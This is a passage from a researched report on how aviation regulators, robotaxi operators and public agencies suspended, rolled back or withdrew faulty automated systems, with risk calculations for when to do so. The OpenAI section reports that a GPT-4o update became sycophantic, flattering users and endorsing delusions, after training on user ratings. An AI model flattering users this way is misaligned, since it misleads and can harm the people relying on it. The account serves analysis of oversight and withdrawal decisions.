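The method also lacked explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the risk figures should affect decisions, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The 2025 draft partly addresses this. It recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for the least certain inputs, including human reliability. A range of one pilot in 100 to one in three would have shown the board that it could not rule out the need for urgent action.

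The inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its process for assessing risk, HSToday reported. If so, following the process more closely would not have grounded the aircraft sooner. The FAA needed better evidence about pilots and a rule for what to do when it lacked that evidence.

### The A320 returns to earlier software

The next large case began with a much smaller event on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began descending without a command. The descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. Airbus traced the probable cause to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. Intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data.

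EASA confirmed that a software update had introduced the weakness. According to AeroMorning, the affected computers ran version L104, and the same computers with earlier software were not vulnerable. On 28 November EASA issued an emergency directive, which took effect the next day. From then on, airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

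Airbus's action covered around 6,000 aircraft. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, mechanics could restore the earlier software version, L103+, on newer aircraft in at most a few hours between flights, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Each aircraft could return to service as soon as its own computers were safe, so regulators never had to ground the whole type.

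In the United States, the emergency directive applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour for each, or $255, excluding parts. The other aircraft could keep flying, but their owners could not install the affected version.

A rollback was possible because an update had introduced the fault, and the earlier version was already approved and had a record in service. Airlines knew which computer each aircraft carried, and their mechanics could change it without a redesign. Pilots kept the same automation and needed no new skills.

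Boeing could not restore an earlier version of the 737 MAX, because MCAS had been part of the aircraft since its certification. Boeing had added MCAS to give the aircraft the handling that regulators required. Removing it would have left an aircraft that regulators had not approved, so Boeing had to design, test and certify new software while the fleet stayed grounded.

It also made sense to act on weaker evidence that the A320 fault was dangerous, because the repair was cheap and took three hours. EASA's preliminary assessment described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The FAA's published directive gives no probability of a crash and relies instead on the severity of the worst outcome, an elevator movement strong enough to break the aircraft. Grounding the 737 MAX cost far more, which helps explain why the FAA wanted stronger evidence, but waiting for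 it exposed passengers to a fault that had probably already caused one crash.

EASA did not make the rollback permanent. In July 2026, after a public consultation, it replaced the emergency directive with one that also accepts later computers, as long as Airbus approves them and they are not the affected version. By then, airlines had flown safely on the older software for more than seven months.

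### What can operators of AI systems copy?

A written threshold would be useful for AI systems too. The 300 pharmacies handle 18,000 repeat requests a day. Suppose one approval in 100,000 is dangerous, and one in 20 of those seriously harms a patient. The chain should then expect a serious injury about every 16 weeks. If it has decided beforehand to accept no more than half an expected injury during repairs, the supplier has about eight weeks to fix the system. If the repair takes longer, the chain must restrict or withdraw the system, however long the queue. The FAA's guidelines allow more discretion, but the 737 MAX shows how easily a board can use that discretion to delay.

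The chain should also calculate the risk for the patients in most danger. The average risk may be acceptable while people who take blood thinners face 50 times that risk. A restriction covering only those patients may then be enough, much as the A320 directive grounded only the aircraft that needed work.

EASA could identify every affected computer by its part number. A company that uses AI needs a similar record of which model and version handles each task, including models inside products it has bought. Without one, it cannot tell which tasks a shared fault affects or whether an earlier version is free of it.

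Aviation's exposure records are harder to copy for AI systems. An aircraft fleet can build up millions of flight hours with the same design, and the FAA's main formula assumes that a fault keeps occurring at a constant rate. For parts that wear out, engineers use another calculation that accounts for age. AI systems often fit neither assumption, because a supplier may replace the model every few weeks, and the users and their requests change as well. The pharmacies' record from before the latest update is therefore little evidence of how the current software performs, and three weeks of use may be too short to reveal a rare error.

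Aviation also has fairly good records of how many people each kind of crash kills. The pharmacy chain may not know how often a dangerous approval leads to an injury, because some patients never collect the medicine and others fall ill without anyone linking the illness to it. The chain can still use the formula, but it should try a wide range of injury rates before relying on the answer.

Finally, an airliner has two trained pilots on board who notice at once when it descends unexpectedly, even if their manual skills have faded, whereas a patient who receives the wrong pair of drugs may notice nothing for days. An operator that relies on staff to catch the system's errors has to estimate how often they will, and the FAA got that estimate wrong. The pharmacy chain could measure this rate by adding known dangerous combinations to the approvals its pharmacists check and counting how many they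 stop before the medicine leaves the counter.

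## What happened when robotaxi fleets were suspended?

A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, has no human operator on board to catch its errors, but a passenger who can't get one can usually call a car with a human driver. Both do the same job on the same streets, and police and insurers record their crashes, so a robotaxi company can compare its system with human drivers more directly than most operators of AI can. Even so, crash rates have seldom determined whether a fleet stayed on the road.

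### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise belonged to General Motors. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

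That restriction was in force on 2 October, when a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

A person driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian. Its driving on afterwards is harder to excuse, because Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

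Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that meeting. Staff had planned to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably interrupted it. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

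On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Cruise is the only company to have lost both, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other American city, and in November it stopped those with a person at the wheel.

### A fault and a breach of trust

The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the company's cars were unsafe for the public and it had misrepresented safety information.

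In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to repair the safety fault, changing the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that without the change a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, far too few to measure such a rate. Restricting the cars to certain hours or districts would not have removed the fault, because a car could hit a pedestrian on any street. It was therefore reasonable to stop the fleet until the update was ready, and for this fault alone a few weeks might have been enough.

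An update could not fix the second problem, because a regulator depends on the company for most of what it knows about a driverless car, including whether a repair works. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors over a false report.

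In April 2024, Cruise sent cars back onto the road in Phoenix, with people driving them to collect map data. Later the software drove while an employee supervised. These drivers were preparing the cars, so they did not replace the lost service. In San Francisco, passengers could still use Waymo or a ride-hailing app with human drivers.

Cruise never resumed driverless rides. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had set Cruise back a year against its competitors, but GM closed the business for commercial reasons, not because it had found the repaired cars dangerous.

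### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a vehicle recall is a formal report of a safety defect and a plan to correct it, and the cars often keep driving. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change the software or the permitted routes remotely, so the restrictions it has imposed alongside recalls have varied widely.

| Fault | Recall filed | Cars | What Waymo stopped before the repair | Repair |
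|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | Nothing | Software, November 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving at times and places with a high risk of floods | In development when Waymo filed |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway rides | Software, June 2026 |
| Failing to stay stopped at an officer's hand signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | Nothing | Software, complete by 6 November |
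| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway rides | In development in late November |

The flood case had the quickest response. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo restricted its cars the same day through weather controls and map changes. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. A narrow restriction suited this fault because operators can use forecasts and maps to identify most of the danger in advance.

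### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. As a side effect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove off to clear the road.

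The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. Since an update had introduced the fault, Waymo could in principle have restored the earlier version, as airlines did with the A320. That might have brought back older faults, but the cars kept encountering school buses for eight weeks while Waymo investigated and prepared a fix.

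In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were being picked up and dropped off. The district wrote that Waymo cars had passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused the request, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

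Waymo was still installing the new software until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have received it yet. That delay cannot explain the violation the district reported on 1 December, or the one on 12 January 2026 that the NTSB is investigating together with similar events. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

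Waymo's best defence would be that people often pass stopped school buses too. A national survey of bus drivers suggests they do so about 40 million times in a school year. If human ride-hailing drivers had taken over Waymo's trips at school hours, some of them would have passed buses. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the company's filing gives no rate for either people or robotaxis. A fair comparison would also need the number of times each met a stopped bus.

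Without those figures, the district's request was reasonable. It covered one city for a few hours on school days, so Waymo could have continued most of its business there. It also applied to the only situation in which the fault could occur. None of the violations that Waymo traced to this fault led to a collision, but a child crossing to a bus may step out without looking, so one failure could be fatal.

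### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and corrected the root causes.

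According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either not recognised the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

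California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both the permit to carry passengers and the permit to test without a driver (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

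Waymo continued rides on ordinary streets but went back to testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which lets it collect data without relying on the software alone. Passengers who want a quick trip to the airport have to find a human driver or accept a slower route.

There were 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the problem looks much the same in both periods. The June repair may still have helped, since Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn. But the trial before the return was not demanding enough to reveal what was still wrong.

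In the spring, incursions occurred on at least three of 38 days. At that rate, by a rough calculation, even an unrepaired fleet would have about a one in 20 chance of driving for 38 days without one. Waymo would therefore have needed to run such a trial for more than five weeks, with specialists on board, equally heavy freeway driving and no incursions, to be reasonably confident that the software had improved. It began its return nine days after it started installing the update.

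This time the state set the restart criteria. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. The DMV has given no timetable and has not published a mileage or error rate that would count as proof.

### Cars that stop in traffic

A robotaxi usually stops when it cannot determine how to proceed. This is only a nuisance with a single car, but it can close a city's roads if a hundred cars stop.

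On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote employee. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them quickly, and cars stood still in the road while they waited. Waymo suspended its service across the city that evening and resumed it the next day. It then changed the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would need less help.

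The remote staff were a fallback staffed for an ordinary day, like the team that typed in flight plans at NATS. Cars that depend on that help also cannot always clear the road when the company suspends the service. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area and keep others from entering, Sierra Daily News reports. An order to leave will only work if the cars can still move.

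In a larger stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted in live traffic after a reported system failure. Some were on elevated roads, where passengers waited until police or company staff reached them. Police said nobody was injured, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

China suspended its authorisation for robotaxis after the Wuhan failure. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the authorisation was back in force by late July. Neither China's suspension nor San Francisco's began with a serious crash, but China's lasted several months and San Francisco's less than a day. Waymo could identify its problem at once because the power cut and the queue of requests were visible. A failure inside the company's own system gives a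 regulator more reason to wait for an explanation.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports. For the human baseline, they used police crash records and traffic estimates from the same cities, counted only similar vehicles on similar roads, and raised the injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police.

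A 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead. Its baseline came from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers.

| Study | Miles without a driver | Outcome | Reduction compared with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
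| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% | not given here |

By June 2026, Waymo was reporting more than 170 million miles and 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Potter reports that by November Waymo was citing 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

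Thirteen times fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 92 per cent. These crashes are so rare that the difference between 92 and 95 per cent could be due to chance. If comparable human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes, a 92 per cent reduction leaves three and a 95 per cent reduction leaves two. Three crashes are also compatible with a true reduction of anything from about 78 to 98 per cent, and even 78 per cent would be a large benefit.

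The evidence on injury crashes on city streets is strong. Waymo employees did much of the research and the company supplies the mileage, but the crash reports and police data are public, so outsiders can check most of the calculation. Comparisons with two baselines, one from police records and one from insurance claims, also support the same conclusion.

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 170 million miles of average human driving would produce only about two. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate matched that of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues compared driving only on ordinary streets, so their results cannot show whether Waymo's freeway service was safer than human driving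 when California stopped it.

The average driver may also be the wrong baseline for a suspension, because that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A passenger who loses a robotaxi will often get a ride-hailing driver, who is probably sober and may have a newer car. How much harm a suspension does depends on the drivers who take over, and they may drive more safely than average.

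In January 2026, after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, Waymo used a more demanding baseline, an attentive human driver. It said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. In this comparison, the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. A cautious driver might have been going more slowly outside a school, so the choice of starting speed could determine the result.

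Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). A regulator can use such a ratio only if it knows the miles driven, the kinds of crash counted and the human baseline. Waymo's results cannot support Li's claim because the two companies use different systems in different traffic.

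### Does a suspension cost lives?

If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, suspending them moves passengers to more dangerous drivers. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 4 million miles and robotaxis have one every 50 million, which is close to the ratio Waymo reports. A fleet that drives 20 million miles a month would have 1.2 serious crashes in three months, while human drivers would have 15 over the same 60 million miles. A three-month suspension would then cause about 14 additional serious crashes, and nobody would connect them with the decision to suspend.

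Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, made a similar argument about introducing self-driving cars. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

The figure of 14 is an upper estimate, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home, and human drivers would not replace every mile that robotaxis drive empty. The argument also applies mainly to a full suspension. Waymo's freeway restriction left most of its street service running, which is the part of its operation with the best safety evidence. The restriction still added some risk, because street routes cross more junctions and freeways have fewer deaths per mile than most other roads.

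Critics of this argument point out that a good average can hide a rare and severe fault. In 2023 Cruise reported fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles, and nothing in that record indicated that a car might drag someone. However, a rare fault does not automatically outweigh the benefit. Cruise's most pessimistic estimate was one such crash in 10 million miles. At that rate, the fault alone would have caused 40 per cent as many serious crashes as the human drivers in the example have in total. At Cruise's most optimistic estimate, it would have caused 4 per cent as many. A regulator that had seen only one such crash could not know which estimate was closer, and could reasonably stop the fleet for the short time a repair required.

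Past miles are less informative when cars run the same software, because they share its faults. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still get it right, but Waymo's incursions came in groups of five, seven and three. The school-bus fault arrived with a single software release, so the millions of safe miles before August 2025 were no evidence against it. Shared software also makes repairs faster than retraining thousands of human drivers. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in the June recall within two weeks.

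Crash rates also leave out some harms. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its robotaxis entered freeway work zones in the autumn, so those incidents add nothing to its injury rate, although they put road workers at risk. The rate also omits fire engines blocked by stopped robotaxis and passengers stranded on elevated roads. These omissions are a good reason to count near misses and blocked roads as well as crashes. They give less reason to assume that human drivers do better, because people also drive into work zones, where crashes kill about 900 people a year in the United States.

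Consent is the hardest objection to measure. Unlike passengers, road workers and children at bus stops are exposed to robotaxis without choosing to be. Nobody asks for their consent to human drivers either, so the lack of individual consent cannot by itself justify a suspension. Instead, officials accept the risk on the public's behalf through a permit system, after the company discloses what it knows. Austin's school district had no part in that decision and could only ask for a restriction. In San Francisco, Cruise had withheld the most important fact. It could not then keep its permits by arguing that robotaxis save lives, because the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise for much of the safety data.

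## What have AI companies and public agencies withdrawn, and what replaced it?

Robotaxi companies must report crashes and recalls to regulators, so outsiders can follow a suspension from start to finish. Most other organisations that use AI have no such duty. Information about their withdrawals comes largely from journalists, lawsuits and the organisations' own announcements, which usually explain why a system stopped but include little about who did the work afterwards.

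### Counting withdrawals

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned systems in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The repository held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records how a system's developer or user responded, using 13 words such as "suspension", "disabled" and "withdrawal". They found 143 entries and excluded 52. In 77 of the remaining 91, the system was already in use when the organisation gave it up.

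Some of the 52 excluded entries did not involve an AI system. In others, the organisation had brought the system back or changed it. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its applicant-screening software and kept the rest. The count therefore leaves out temporary withdrawals, including any in which staff did the work until the system was repaired.

The 91 cases make up about 4 per cent of the repository. This figure doesn't measure how likely an organisation is to abandon a system after an incident, because the repository includes events where no operator could withdraw anything, such as fake videos made by anonymous people, and misses systems that organisations dropped quietly. The 28 practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached the public. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 of the 91 cases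 in the repository, but the practitioners more often mentioned technical problems, changed priorities and a lack of money or expertise.

Popchanovska and colleagues counted responses to incidents rather than abandoned systems. They used a language model to extract the reported responses from one news article per entry, and classified 6,893 of their 9,705 entries. Depending on the database, 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of the classified entries reported a restriction on a system or its use, a category that includes taking a product offline. These make up roughly one in six of all 9,705 entries. Courts, police or regulators took action in 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of the classified entries.

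These percentages are approximate because the model sometimes mislabelled a response. It counted OpenAI's decision to remind ChatGPT users to take breaks as a restriction, but not a publisher's decision to pause its AI-written articles. The figures also include restrictions that companies announced but may never have carried out. Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any response reduced harm, so their study shows only that restrictions are a common response to publicised incidents.

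### Why abandonment can take years

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful systems, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They chose well-documented cases from different fields, so this proportion is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed in general.

Johnson and colleagues describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence about it, publicise what they find and argue with its owner. The owner, a court or a legislature then decides what to do. The last phase, called "death", covers the move away from the system and any attempt to repair the damage.

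Each phase can cause delay. Pittsburgh used crime-prediction software for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Some owners dispute the evidence or attack the people who present it, and others respond only to publicity. Oregon's child welfare department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after a critical news story.

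Court cases took longest. In Arkansas, software cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received, and one of them wrote to the state asking it to have people do the assessments again. The state abandoned the software three years later, after losing in court. In a similar case in Idaho, the claimants' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before settling.

Companies withdrew consumer products faster than agencies withdrew systems that made decisions about people. A chatbot's users can see its answers and share them, while someone who loses benefits may not know that software made the decision. A chatbot is also easier to remove than a system that an agency's other work depends on. When courts ordered officials to stop using software to allocate care, the officials had no fallback ready and had to rush to set up a new process and train human assessors.

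### OpenAI restores an earlier GPT-4o

The decision is quicker when the owner can see the fault for itself and has a replacement ready. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI described the sequence of events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

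| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 26–27 April | Monitored use, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation |
| 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its account of what had gone wrong |

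The change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm while OpenAI's engineers prepared the rollback. Free users got the earlier version before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the measurements ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

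The training and the trial both relied on users' approval. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal helped make the model more agreeable, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial then measured whether users liked the updated model. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on that measure, so good results were weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

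The rollback was fast partly because OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and had been using the earlier version only days before. But it also removed intended improvements, such as better use of memory and more recent data. The earlier version may also have been sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's account gives no figures comparing how often the two versions flattered users.

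OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials went well. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and would announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Michigan gives fraud decisions back to staff

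In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to penalise them. Government Technology reports that the software ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and also judged cases going back to 2007. In less than two years it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state seized wages and tax refunds from people it had falsely accused.

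One rule caused many of the errors. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency averaged them across the quarter. Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would therefore appear to have worked in March too. The agency treated this as evidence of fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Signs of trouble appeared while the system was still running. The number of benefit appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August, the agency stopped automating fraud decisions and left them to trained staff.

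The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began to review its earlier fraud findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93 per cent of the first batch, more than 20,000 findings that the computer had made alone, were wrong. The agency's final results, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed.

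| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, but this does not show that investigators prevented half the errors, because the computer referred only some cases to them and those cases may have differed from the start. An error rate of 44 per cent is also extremely high for accusations of fraud.

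Investigators did no better than the computer mostly because they worked with the same faulty evidence. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had been involved, and 72 per cent of those reversals were due to the averaging of wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A person can call a claimant, which the software evidently did not do, but staff had not obtained the information the first time either.

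In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The worst failure was treating honest mistakes as fraud, which carries a penalty.

It is less clear how well staff have decided fraud cases since August 2015. In the year to September 2016, judges changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions on appeal. That figure covers all kinds of cases, some of which may predate the change, and people often bring new facts to a hearing. Still, it suggests that many other errors remained after the agency removed the automatic decisions.

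Manual work can also harm honest people by making them wait. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. The pandemic had caused a surge in claims, so the backlog is not evidence that returning fraud decisions to staff failed. MiDAS was still helping to close cases by applying rules. It might have closed more if it had been allowed to decide fraud, but given its earlier record, that is unlikely to have been an improvement.

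Michigan's unemployment agency withdrew one kind of decision from its MiDAS software but kept using the software. In 2022 it hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, according to the agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). The part that handles benefits was still awaiting replacement in 2026, according to the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*. Keeping MiDAS meant the agency did not have to process every claim on paper, but staff still saw cases through software designed around the old rules.

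### England replaces a formula with teachers' grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. For A-levels, which largely decide university admission, schools sent the exam regulator, Ofqual, the grade they expected each student to achieve and a ranking of students in each subject.

Teachers tend to be optimistic about grades, so Ofqual used a formula rather than simply awarding the grades they expected. For larger groups, the formula predicted the spread of grades at a school from the school's past results and the students' earlier exams, then assigned those grades in the order of the ranking. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade could therefore miss it, whatever the teacher expected. For very small groups, which are more common at private schools, the formula used teachers' grades.

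Students received their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades, and students protested in the streets. On 17 August the government dropped the formula and gave every student either the teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. Ofqual's figures for England, rounded here, show the effect on top grades.

| Year and method | A-level grades at A or A* |
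|---|---|
| 2019, exams | 25% |
| 2020, formula | 28% |
| 2020, after the return to teachers' grades | 38% |
| 2021, teachers' grades | 44% |
| 2023, exams | 27% |

The change of method raised the share of top grades by about ten percentage points in four days. If the students of 2020 were about as able as those of 2019, roughly a third of their final top grades would have been lower in a normal year. Nobody can identify which ones, because there were no exam papers to compare them with.

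The formula decided individual grades, often unfairly, but it also stopped schools from giving too many high ones. When the government removed the formula, it removed that limit too. A milder option would have been to keep a limit on the national total of high grades while letting schools appeal for individual students, but hearing the appeals would have taken weeks, and universities were filling their places within days.

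More students now met the conditions of their university offers than universities had expected. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine, but some applicants still had to wait a year for a place. High grades also became less useful for comparing students from different years. Ofqual did not bring national results back close to their 2019 level until 2023.

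The return to teachers' grades was still defensible. A student who lost a place because of their school's past results suffered a serious personal injustice, while the harm from generous grades was spread over many people. The change was also quick because schools had already submitted every grade. But it did not restore the usual human method, in which examiners mark written papers. Teachers had estimated the grades expecting Ofqual to adjust them, and the government then used the estimates for a purpose they were not designed for.

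### Withdrawals without a replacement

Some organisations have withdrawn a system and had nobody to take over. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff, the people who could most easily have taken over from its wellness chatbot, Tessa. Shortly afterwards, activists reported that Tessa was giving harmful advice. The charity's head of communications accused one of them of lying, then retracted the accusation after a public outcry, and the charity took Tessa offline.

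An outside order can have the same effect. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, Italian users had to find another tool or do without. OpenAI resumed the service that spring after correcting several of the violations, while the authority continued its investigation. The corrections mainly concerned how OpenAI handled personal data, so restoring the service did not require a human replacement.

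The publisher of CNET, a technology news site that also had human writers, paused its AI-written articles in early 2023 after readers found errors and copied phrases. It told staff in January that it would stop using the tool to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use it again. CNET eventually corrected more than half of the AI-written articles, although it had assured readers that a human editor checked each one before publication. That many corrections is a reason for caution about relying on human approval as the main safeguard when a system returns.

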